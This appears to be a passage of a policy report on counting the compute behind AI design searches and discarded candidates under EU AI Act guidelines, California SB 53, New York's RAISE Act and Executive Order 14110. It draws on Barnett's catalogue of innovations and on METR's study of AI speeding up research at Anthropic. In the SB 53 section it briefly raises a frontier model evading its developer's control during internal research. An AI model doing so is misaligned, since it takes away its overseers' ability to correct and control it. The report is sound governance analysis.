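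Kaplan's statement covers the training of released models, not the research that produced their designs. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H800s costs about $190 million at $2 per GPU-hour and 30% utilisation, or about 2% of that quarter's spending. The comparison is only rough, because Anthropic also uses other chips and the $10 billion presumably includes the large cost of serving customers.

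McCandlish concludes that a compute threshold of 10²⁶ on its own may miss capable models, and he says it left an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ instead. The company expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most developers because it considers its training unusually efficient. McCandlish also argues that policy should consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, not only the size of one training run.

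Kaplan made the disclosure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which also reports the trend in another measure, Anthropic's pretraining loss. Pretraining loss is how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published OpenAI's trend a month earlier and suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on loss.

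Unlike a FLOP count, a loss measurement reflects the benefit of a better architecture, wherever the developer got it. But it doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning, and Kaplan considers it an incomplete basis for a limit.

None of these disclosures shows what share of a company's experiments belongs to automated design campaigns. The 10,000-trial search in the earlier worked example would cost about $20,000. OpenAI's $4.5 billion of other development spending in 2024 could have paid for about 225,000 such searches, but it may not have run any. Anthropic's measure of AI-led work doesn't show the share either, because it includes tasks such as debugging and data analysis and might leave out a conventional evolutionary search that a person set up.

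### The compute behind 36 innovations

Large budgets don't prove that useful ideas need large amounts of compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined how much compute went into inventions that developers adopted. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI.

The catalogue covers 36 innovations in pretraining, the main stage of training on large amounts of text. All were used in Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the earlier models these two built on. Barnett chose these models because they were the strongest open ones when released and their developers had described the training in detail. The innovations include changes to architecture, data processing, number formats and the training procedure, and methods for dividing a training run among many chips.

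For each innovation, Barnett estimated the FLOP for every model trained in the original paper and added up the estimates. The sum includes ablations, which are test runs that leave out one feature to measure its effect. Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the hardware. The original Transformer, for instance, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, on one machine with eight P100 chips.

Nine of the 36 needed almost no FLOP. Most of these do the same mathematics faster, so a few training steps are enough to test them. They can still need a lot of hardware. One of the nine, a method for splitting up a training run, ran on chips with the combined speed of about 480 H100s.

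The most compute-intensive entry is multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict several tokens at once. Its experiments took 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1/26 of the EU threshold. All 36 entries add up to about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 4% of the final run of Llama 3.1 405B.

Barnett then asked how many of these innovations would have stayed within a cap on compute. A cap is stricter than a threshold, because it forbids work above the limit instead of attaching duties to it. Limiting each innovation to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of them, and so would limiting the hardware to eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US controls on chip exports are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

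### Published successes and hidden failures

Much of the difference between Barnett's totals and the billions of dollars in Denain and Wu's comparison comes from what each one counts. Barnett counts the experiments in a successful paper, but a company also pays for failed ideas, early attempts that no paper mentions, and synthetic data.

The uncounted compute can be very large, as it was in Strubell and colleagues' project. Barnett acknowledges the problem and describes the estimates as a lower bound on the compute that researchers used. Researchers may have needed less than the estimates, because a team under a cap could run smaller experiments, stop weak ones sooner or take longer.

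Counting the failures would put more innovations above any given cap, but more careful research would bring some back below it. Barnett has no data on the size of either effect and suggests interviewing researchers about how much compute their published papers leave out.

The hardware result is less certain than the FLOP result. Barnett found hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and nine of the eleven that used the most FLOP have none. If those nine ran on large clusters, as seems likely, a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out more than half the innovations.

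### Why the finding may not last

The statement that half the innovations would survive a strict cap is an average over eleven years, and the later ones used much more compute. Sorting Barnett's entries by date shows the change:

| Cap per innovation | 2014–2023 (28 innovations) | 2024 (8 innovations) | All 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| 10²² FLOP | 23 | 1 | 24 |
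| 10²³ FLOP | 26 | 3 | 29 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 28 | 8 | 36 |

A cap of 10²¹ FLOP would have allowed 18 of the 28 innovations from before 2024 but none of the eight from 2024. Those eight are a small sample, and most came from large developers that test their ideas on bigger models than a university could afford. Recent innovators used more compute, but this comparison can't establish how much of it they needed.

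Barnett's trend estimates support the same conclusion. The compute behind an innovation has grown by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), excluding innovations with negligible FLOP, and the speed of the hardware used has grown by a factor of 2.14 a year. Computing power per dollar has improved by only about 1.3 times a year, so cheaper chips don't explain the rise. If the trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP on hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett accepts that caps at that level might slow progress.

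Some gains may also need testing at larger scale before a developer risks an expensive final run on them, because a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Barnett notes that these tests often take much more compute than the first demonstration, and that only some of the catalogued papers include them.

Two pairs of entries show a developer repeating another's work. Training a model to fill gaps in the middle of a text took 6.55 × 10²² FLOP in the original 2022 paper, and DeepSeek used another 8.64 × 10²² FLOP to validate the method in 2024. DeepSeek also used 1.74 × 10²³ FLOP on its own version of multi-token prediction, eight months after the original paper. These cases suggest that validation takes a lot of compute, but they don't prove that smaller tests would have given the wrong answer.

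### Is experimental compute the bottleneck?

More recent evidence from inside Anthropic has started a related dispute. A team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the team's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

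The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the team includes other companies' models. Readers also can't check much of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what the team had found most informative.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that the 80% leaves out the compute used for experiments. Researchers with AI assistants can think of and code more tests, but they need chips to run them, so a company whose staff become more productive has a strong reason to buy more experimental compute as well. Tadepalli represents this with a model by Ryan Greenblatt:

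Progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI. If AI doubles the labour and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 1.46. If compute doubles too, the factor is 2. By this calculation, AI's own contribution to the acceleration falls below 50%. Tadepalli argues that the result doesn't depend on this exact equation and supports rules restricting R&D compute.

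METR and Tadepalli could both be right about compute, because a company can double its experiments without making any single training run larger.

The equation also gives less reason for optimism about caps than Barnett's catalogue gives about innovation. It implies that cutting R&D compute by four-fifths would roughly halve the rate of progress. Larsen and Dean (2026) reach a similar conclusion using a different method in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They roughly estimate that moving compute out of capabilities research from January 2027, with a cap of 15%, would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves itself.

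Neither calculation is strong evidence about the effects of a severe limit on experimental compute. The exponents in the equation are assumptions, and researchers would change their methods if compute became scarce. Jaffe and Sherburn's finding that AI systems are becoming more efficient at choosing experiments suggests that they could adapt quickly. Barnett's data, on the other hand, describe inventions from a period when the leading companies had plenty of compute. On this evidence, less experimental compute would probably slow the leading companies, but many useful ideas would still be within reach of small teams.

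### What a threshold on design work would cover

A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP per design campaign would have covered none of the searches described in the earlier sections and, judging by their published experiments, none of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue. If Barnett's trend continues, the median compute-intensive innovation will reach 10²⁵ FLOP around 2030 or 2031. Until then, the threshold would apply only to exceptionally large campaigns, which only companies with budgets like OpenAI's or Anthropic's could easily afford.

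Lowering the threshold to 10²³ FLOP would cover seven of the 36 catalogued innovations but leave out the other 29, including the Transformer. No FLOP threshold can cover the nine that needed almost no compute. The lower threshold would also apply to many ordinary research projects, because 10²³ FLOP costs only about $185,000 on H100s at $2 an hour and 30% utilisation.

Counting a developer's own experiments would also miss the compute behind designs it borrowed. DeepSeek developed only five of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3. The published experiments behind those five used about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP in total, so including them would add only about 5% of the EU threshold to the model's count. The other twelve would add nothing because they were developed outside DeepSeek.

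A threshold on a company's total development compute would be easier to set. By the rough conversion above, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP a year would have covered OpenAI in 2024 but probably not MiniMax or Z.ai, while 10²⁵ would have covered all three. A company-wide threshold would also remove the reason to split a large campaign into small ones, since every trial would count towards the same total.

Such a total can't show whether the compute went to architecture search, synthetic data or an abandoned model. Anthropic's published categories don't separate these uses either. The closest idea in its September analysis, as EconoTimes describes it, is to limit the share of compute available to AI research agents. To apply that limit, someone would have to decide which jobs belong to an agent. Under proposals such as Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*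 (2026), outside auditors would check the classification.

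## The EU AI Act and the compute behind a model's design

The EU's AI Act applies its main compute threshold to individual models, not to projects or companies. Article 51(2) covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. If training one takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model with these capabilities counts as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, and its provider, the company that puts it on the EU market under its own name, must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

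The threshold applies to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for a model's training, a phrase the article doesn't define. According to Recital 111, part of the Act's preamble, the amount includes computation for "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Architecture search isn't among the examples, though its purpose is to produce a better model. A lawyer could argue that a search counts because it enhances the model that later uses the design, or that it doesn't because it only helps the developer decide which model to build.

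The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out its official interpretation of the Act's rules for these models and include an annex on counting compute. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and it alone enforces this part of the Act, through its AI Office.

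### Two definitions of training compute

For a model below the systemic-risk class, training compute means only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. The Commission uses this definition to decide whether a model is general-purpose. As a rule of thumb, a model qualifies if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

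Discarded candidates don't count under the narrow definition, because training them doesn't update any parameters in the released model. The final training run of the larger Nemotron-Flash model used 7.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the 10²³ criterion. If discarded candidates counted, it would take 540 to 900 trials like those in NVIDIA's search to bring the combined total above the criterion.

Cumulative training compute is broader. It applies to models with systemic risk and also helps determine whether a model belongs in that class, so any provider near 10²⁵ FLOP has to calculate it. The European Commission considers it impossible to list everything that should be included, because training methods change too fast. Its general rule is that providers should count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities".

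Developers have no separate duties for the candidates in a search, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. A candidate's compute can therefore count only as part of the released model's total. Many of the networks in the earlier sections would fall outside the rules for general-purpose models even after release, because they can do little beyond one narrow task, such as sorting particle jets.

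### What the annex adds to the total and what it leaves out

If a provider trains a model on private synthetic data, it has to count the compute used to generate that data, including the samples it threw away. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. All 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to get the ten. If a provider uses a model with 100 billion active parameters to generate a trillion tokens and keeps a tenth of them, it has to count about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, not just the 2 × 10²² used to generate the tokens it kept.

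Under the annex, when a provider merges or averages the weights of several models, or starts training from existing weights, the compute that produced those weights also counts. In a search with weight inheritance, such as Google's in 2017, this includes the compute used to train the winning model's ancestors but not the other branches. The Commission doesn't explain how to count compute when a mutation keeps some of the parent's weights and resets others. Counting every ancestor in full would be simplest and would give an upper limit.

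The table matches the main inclusions and exemptions with the parts of a design campaign they seem to apply to. The last column is interpretation, since the annex doesn't mention architecture search.

| Compute | Counted? | Possible equivalent in a design campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's own weights | Yes | Final training run |
| Training weights that the model inherits | Yes | The winner's line of ancestors |
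| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes | Candidate datasets in a search for better training data |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | The same datasets, if the developer publishes them |
| Purely diagnostic work, such as model evaluations | No | Testing the finished model |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | No | Training a model that predicts candidates' scores |
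| Training the parent model used in distillation | No | Training a teacher for the final model |
| Work that helps only through lessons learnt by humans | No | Experiments that an engineer plans and interprets |

Scoring the candidates is probably not "purely diagnostic", because the scores determine which designs survive. The list also has no entry for a language model that proposes candidates. Its training might count as training an auxiliary model, but the exemption doesn't extend to the compute the model uses to write proposals. This gap matters little in practice because, by the first section's estimate, a thousand proposals take about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a millionth of the threshold.

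### The 30% margin

Providers may use any method to estimate their compute if they judge the result to be accurate within 30% of the figure they report. They must also document their assumptions and uncertainties. The annex describes the two methods from the first section, using hardware records and counting operations, and treats all operations equally whatever their number format. If the number of chips changes over time, the provider calculates each period separately and adds up the results, which suits a search whose number of workers varies.

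If a provider reports 10²⁵ FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 7 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁵. A provider whose model took 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore, in good faith, report an amount just under the threshold. The margin allows for error, though, and doesn't let a provider subtract 30% from its best estimate.

Some typical errors in counting a search would fit within the 30% margin. Ignoring the idle workers in the first section's example produces an error of 25% of the reported figure. A hardware-based estimate for Google's random-selection control could have been 450 times too high, which is far outside the margin. Leaving out the search altogether can also change the total by far more than 30%, and the margin doesn't determine whether a provider may leave it out.

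### When an algorithm learns the lessons

The most important exemption for design campaigns covers compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". The European Commission's two examples are exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques, and failed experiments in generating synthetic data, whose results the developer discards.

Suppose an engineer trains 1,000 small models, studies the results and uses them to design a larger model. The small models helped the large one only through what the engineer learnt, so the exemption applies. Now suppose an evolutionary program runs 1,000 trials of the same size and passes the winning design on for final training. The engineer sees only that design and may not know why it won. The program used the results of the other 999 trials without anyone needing to look at them.

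On a literal reading, the exemption doesn't cover the program's trials, because a human did not learn the lessons from them, or at least was not the only one to use those lessons. It also doesn't cover searches run by language models, such as ASI-Arch. The general rule would therefore count the trials' compute, because they contributed to the final model's capabilities.

The rule on synthetic data supports this reading. If generating 100 samples was necessary to get the best ten, then training 1,000 candidates was arguably necessary to find the best one. The drafting history may support it too. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, a working paper from April 2025, proposed leaving out all activities before the large pretraining run, including "smaller test runs, and hyperparameter tuning" (hyperparameters are training settings such as the learning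 rate). The Commission dropped that wording from the final text three months later, possibly because it no longer wanted such a broad exclusion.

There is also a good case for not counting the trials. Article 51(2) refers to the computation used for a model's own training, and a discarded candidate is a different model that adds no weights to the released one. The ten selected samples in the Commission's example become training data and change the model's weights directly, whereas a discarded candidate contributes only a score. Non-binding guidelines also cannot extend the Act beyond its articles.

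The other exemptions also suggest that compute spent on rejected candidates need not be counted. A provider may leave out the compute used to train the parent model in distillation, even though that model's outputs shape the released model's weights. It would be odd, then, to count the compute used to train a model that was only compared with others and rejected.

The Commission also treats the large pretraining run as the start of a model's lifecycle, and a footnote acknowledges that smaller experimental runs may come first. This suggests that the Commission kept the idea in the April draft but dropped its wording. One could also say that people do learn from an automated search, since they end up with a better design, which resembles the Commission's own example of research that produces more efficient training techniques.

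Neither reading is settled law. Although counting the search better fits the wording of the exemption in the guidelines, leaving it out better fits the wording of the Act, which outranks them. A provider that leaves out the compute used on discarded candidates therefore probably has the stronger case, but it can't be sure that the Commission or a court would agree.

The literal reading would also mean that two companies could run identical trials and release identical models, yet report different totals because an engineer at only one of them had read the results. A company might then assign someone to review each generation of candidates just to qualify for the exemption.

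The condition on human involvement will also matter more as AI takes over research, as it has begun to do at Anthropic. Under the literal reading, more compute would count toward the total each time a company handed experiments over to an agent, even if the experiments stayed the same. The Commission may not have had this in mind when it wrote the exemption in 2025.

### No ruling by December 2026

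The AI Office does not appear to have ruled publicly on automated search. The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the 10²⁵ threshold and says that each case needs its own assessment, but doesn't discuss searches. The July 2025 annex still seems to be current, since the Commission's overview page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, mentions no revision.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, reports that the regulation postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems and banned apps that create fake intimate images of real people, among other changes, but lists no change to Article 51. The AI Office has separately published questions and answers. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes how these treat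 compute thresholds and modified models, and reports no decision on search compute.

The Commission could clarify the point without new legislation. It plans to review the guidelines in light of providers' experience and court rulings, and warns that the list of exemptions may change as technology develops.

### The two-question test

The Commission's Joint Research Centre published different advice in 2025. The study by Erben and colleagues is the work of external experts and doesn't represent the Commission's position. As the first section explained, they would count the computation that directly updates the released model and ignore discarded branches. For techniques that are hard to classify, they propose two questions:

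1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs for training that depend on the model's current state?

The computation counts if the answer to either question is yes. The second question is needed because some methods use most of their compute to create training material and very little to update weights.

The study's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind introduced in 2017 and that learned entirely from games against itself. For each move, its neural network picked out promising options, and a search algorithm refined these choices by exploring how the game might continue. The network then trained on the refined moves, which improved its later choices. Generating one move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, and training on it took about 10¹¹ FLOP.

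A count limited to the weight updates would therefore include only about 0.2% of the compute. The rest counts under the second question, because the positions came from the network's own play at a particular stage and would be much less useful for training a different model. Erben and colleagues use AlphaGo Zero only to illustrate the method. A program that can only play Go isn't a general-purpose model under the Act.

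The test also covers much smaller amounts of compute. The research institute AllenAI trained its Tülu 405B model on pairs of better and worse answers. One step required running an earlier version of the model to calculate how likely that version was to give each answer. Erben and colleagues would count this step because its results are useful only for training this model. The step and the training on the pairs together took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for the original model.

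A discarded candidate that was trained from scratch fails both parts of the test. Training it updates no weights in the final model, and the program uses its score to choose what to try next, not as training data. AlphaGo Zero's self-play and an evolutionary search are both loops in which an algorithm learns from its own results, but self-play uses those results to update the model's weights, while a search uses them to choose the design. The human-lessons exemption depends instead on whether a person or an algorithm learns from the results.

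Some searches are harder to classify. A program that picks the final model's next training data based on the model's current mistakes would count, since the study gives this kind of data selection as an example. In population-based training, weaker models copy the weights of stronger ones and abandon their own. The abandoned models influence which weights are kept, but none of their output becomes training data, so they would probably not count, even though the search happens during the final model's own training.

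### Where the study and the guidelines disagree

Erben and colleagues argue that experimental branches advance the field more than they improve any particular model, much like the earlier research a developer draws on. This argument is weaker when the developer keeps the winning design secret, because then only its own models benefit. Heim and Koessler would also count only the main training run, but this is not independent support because Lennart Heim is an author of both works.

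Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, whereas the Commission counts it unless the data is public. They acknowledge that their approach is in tension with recital 111, which explicitly names synthetic data generation.

The two also differ on models that start from existing weights or are assembled from several smaller models. The Commission adds up the compute behind all the weights that go into a model, while Erben and colleagues would take only the largest figure among the component models. If a developer combined ten models trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, the Commission's rule would give 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the study's would give 9 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold. Erben and colleagues concede that developers could use this to hide compute, but they see no evidence so far that it would become common.

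Another of their proposals would reduce paperwork by letting providers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of total compute, unless the regulator asked for it. But providers would have to report two estimates, one based on hardware and one based on parameters and data. Comparing the two could reveal a search that the provider had left out, if the hardware records covered all of its chips.

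### One campaign, three totals

Suppose a developer trains 1,000 candidates with 10²² FLOP each and then trains a final model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A candidate could have 3 billion parameters and train on about 560 billion tokens. The final model could have 30 billion parameters and train on 11 trillion tokens.

| What the provider counts | Calculation | Total FLOP | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
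| Every candidate and the final run | 1,000 × 10²² + 2 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| The final run and ten candidates in its line of inherited weights | 10 × 10²² + 2 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | No |
| The final run alone | 2 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ | No |

The total of 2.1 × 10²⁴ applies if each of the ten candidates started from the weights of the one before, and the final model started from the weights of the tenth. The Commission's rule on inherited weights would then include the compute for all ten. If the final model started from scratch, the total would be 2 × 10²⁴, unless compute for the discarded candidates also counts.

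Inheritance makes little difference here, because the ten ancestors add 5% to the compute of the final run. That is well within the Commission's margin of error and below the 20% that Erben and colleagues would exempt from detailed tracking. The model crosses the threshold only if the other 990 candidates are also counted, although each used just a thousandth of the threshold amount.

The search would be very large compared with the published campaigns. On H100 chips at 30% utilisation, it would take about 9.3 million GPU-hours and cost $18.5 million at $2 an hour, compared with about $3.7 million for the final run. But its compute would equal only about a fifth of MiniMax's estimated development compute for a year, so a large developer could afford it.

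A smaller search could also push the total over the threshold if the final run were larger. It would take more than 800 candidates with a final run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but just over 100 with a final run of 9 × 10²⁴. A final run above 10²⁵ crosses the threshold by itself, so the search doesn't affect the model's classification. The dispute over discarded candidates therefore concerns models with unusually large searches and models whose final runs come close to the threshold.

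Erben and colleagues also recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, so that regulators could concentrate on the most advanced models. The Commission hasn't raised it. The example would stay below that threshold even with every candidate's compute included.

### Who carries the cost of a reused design

Counting the whole search also creates a problem when a developer reuses a design. Suppose the developer in the example uses the same design for a small phone model, with a final run of 10²³ FLOP. Adding the full search brings the model's total to 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the law would presume that it has the capabilities of the most advanced systems.

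The provider could contest this under Article 52(2), but it would have to show that the model doesn't present systemic risks, and its duties would continue while the Commission considered the case. Dividing the search's compute among all the models that use the design would avoid the problem, but the annex has no rule for doing so, and a developer can't know in advance how many models will use the design.

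The annex's exemption for publicly accessible synthetic data suggests that a developer might be able to leave its design search out of the compute total if it published the result, though the Commission hasn't said so. Several models can use the result of one search, which is a practical reason to leave design searches out of a per-model total. If a regulator wants to cover them, a separate threshold for search campaigns would avoid counting the same search again for each model.

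### What the Commission would see

Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider should estimate cumulative compute before the large pretraining run begins. Including a search's compute would be fairly easy at that point, since the search is normally over and the provider can add up the compute of its logged trials. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the total to two significant figures and describing how it estimated it. The guidelines don't require a breakdown by run.

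In the example, a provider that leaves out the search gets a total of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and does not have to notify. Only the developer and whoever supplied the chips have a record of the other 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation on the training process, computing resources and energy consumption, which the AI Office can request, though some open-source models are exempt. Whether that documentation covers a search again depends on whether the search is part of the model's training.

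The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It could use such a request to ask how a provider treated its design searches.

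The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. If a search led to an exceptionally capable model with a small final training run, designation would be the most direct way to regulate it. But someone would first have to recognise what the model can do, whereas compute can be estimated before the final run starts.

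## US rules that count a model, a cluster or a company

The EU counts compute model by model. In the United States, lawmakers and officials have also looked at a computing site's capacity and a company's size to decide who has duties. The two state laws on the most advanced models start with a per-model threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's.

### The model: California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It applies to foundation models, which learn from broad data and can adapt to many tasks. Such a model is a frontier model if its training used more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The total must include "the original training run" and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes this as cumulative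 compute.

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. Frontier developers must publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state within 15 days about any critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone.

New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition almost word for word. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and its replacement, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the following March. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It allows 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident and exempts academic AI research at the state's accredited universities.

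### Does the search count?

The two definitions list only activities that happen during or after the run that first produces the model's weights. A design search normally comes before that run, so on the natural reading its compute doesn't count.

In California and New York, compute counts only if the developer used it to train the particular model in question, and a candidate discarded during a search is a different model. This is true even if the words "shall include" set a minimum and leave room for other compute. Neither state's law mentions synthetic data or has a general rule like the European Commission's, which counts all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. The case for leaving out a search's compute is therefore stronger in these states than in the EU.

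The total would change slightly if the final model started from a candidate's trained weights. That candidate's training would plausibly be the original run, and everything later would modify "a preceding foundation model". Of the campaign's candidates, only the final model's ancestors would then count. The definition of a frontier developer covers only a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. Another company's compute doesn't count towards this, so a small company that fine-tunes a very large open model is not a frontier developer.

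Suppose a developer runs 10,000 trials of 10²² FLOP each and then trains a final model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The whole project uses 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the state laws would count only the final run, which is a fifth of their 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. On H100s at $2 an hour and 30% utilisation, the search would cost about $185 million. OpenAI's 2024 budget for development outside final runs was more than twenty times that. The final model could still be capable, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 also stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP.

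Part of SB 53 could still apply to a search because of who runs it. A large frontier developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using its frontier models internally. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of those internal risks, by default every three months. If a frontier model plans and runs an architecture search inside the company, that is internal use. The assessments would concern what the model might do, such as evade the developer's control, so the company wouldn't have to add up the compute used in the trials. If an ordinary evolutionary program ran the same search, the duty to assess it would not arise.

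### The cluster: Executive Order 14110

The federal government had earlier tried counting computing clusters instead. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register (2023) published in November 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster. Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* quotes the initial definition, which required a cluster's machines to be in one data centre, with network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

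This threshold is a computing speed rather than a total amount of compute. It corresponds to about 100,000 H100s calculating with 16-bit numbers, or half as many with 8-bit numbers. Data Center Dynamics noted that the order didn't make clear which precision to use. At 30% utilisation, a site at the threshold performs 10²⁶ operations in 39 days.

The report had to disclose the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. The duty applied regardless of what ran on the cluster, so a developer could not have avoided it by dividing its work into small trials, though it could have by dividing the work among sites. The table shows three ways to run the 10,000 trials from the example, assuming H100s using 16-bit numbers at 30% utilisation.

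| Where the trials run | Peak speed of each site, per second | Length of the search | Cluster report due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site with 120,000 chips | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 32 days | Yes |
| Twelve sites with 10,000 chips each | 10¹⁹ | 32 days | No |
| One site with 10,000 chips | 10¹⁹ | 386 days | No |

Splitting a search across twelve sites adds almost no time, because the workers barely need to communicate. A single large training run is much harder to split because it needs fast links between all its chips. The cluster rule would therefore have been easier to avoid with a search than with a single large run.

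Even when a report was due, officials would have learned little from it, because a company that used its site all month to answer chatbot queries would have reported the same three facts. If the developer rented the chips, the cloud company that owned them would probably have had to file the report, and the developer might have reported nothing.

The order also required developers of "dual-use foundation models" to report "any ongoing or planned activities related to training, developing, or producing" them. These models have at least tens of billions of parameters and could pose serious security risks. The duty applied above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The wording of this duty is broader than that of the state laws, because searching for a model's design is arguably an activity related to developing it. In the example, the duty would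 not have applied, because the final run and every trial are too small. If the final run had exceeded 10²⁶ operations, the developer might have had to report the search as well.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting system in September 2024. Under the proposal (Federal Register, 2024), companies would report every quarter on that quarter's activities and their plans for the next six months. A company that no longer met the conditions would have to keep filing until it had submitted seven reports without changes. A developer that built a cluster for one campaign and then dismantled it would therefore have had to keep reporting for almost two years.

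The bureau based the proposal on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government gather information on whether industry can support national defence. For that purpose, officials wanted to know which companies had the hardware to develop powerful models, whether or not they were using it for that, which helps explain why the proposed rule measured capacity. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule.

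### The company: revenue or research spending

SB 53 applies its revenue threshold only to companies that have already met its model test. The $500 million threshold includes affiliates' revenue and determines which duties a frontier developer has. A company with $10 billion in revenue that uses 10²⁷ FLOP a year on searches, but never trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, has no duties under the law.

Revenue is a poor measure of research, though it is easy to check, because a young company can spend billions of dollars of investors' money on experiments while earning very little. The first version of the RAISE Act came closer to measuring research, with a threshold of $100 million in compute costs. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) describes how a revenue test replaced that threshold. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE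 Act)*, the governor reportedly threatened a veto unless the legislature adopted California's text, and the two sides compromised.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes making the company the main unit of regulation. Its sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This includes spending on "any activity intended to develop or train" such models. Spending on failed trials, discarded branches and the language model that proposes candidates would therefore count, and nobody would have to assign it to a particular release.

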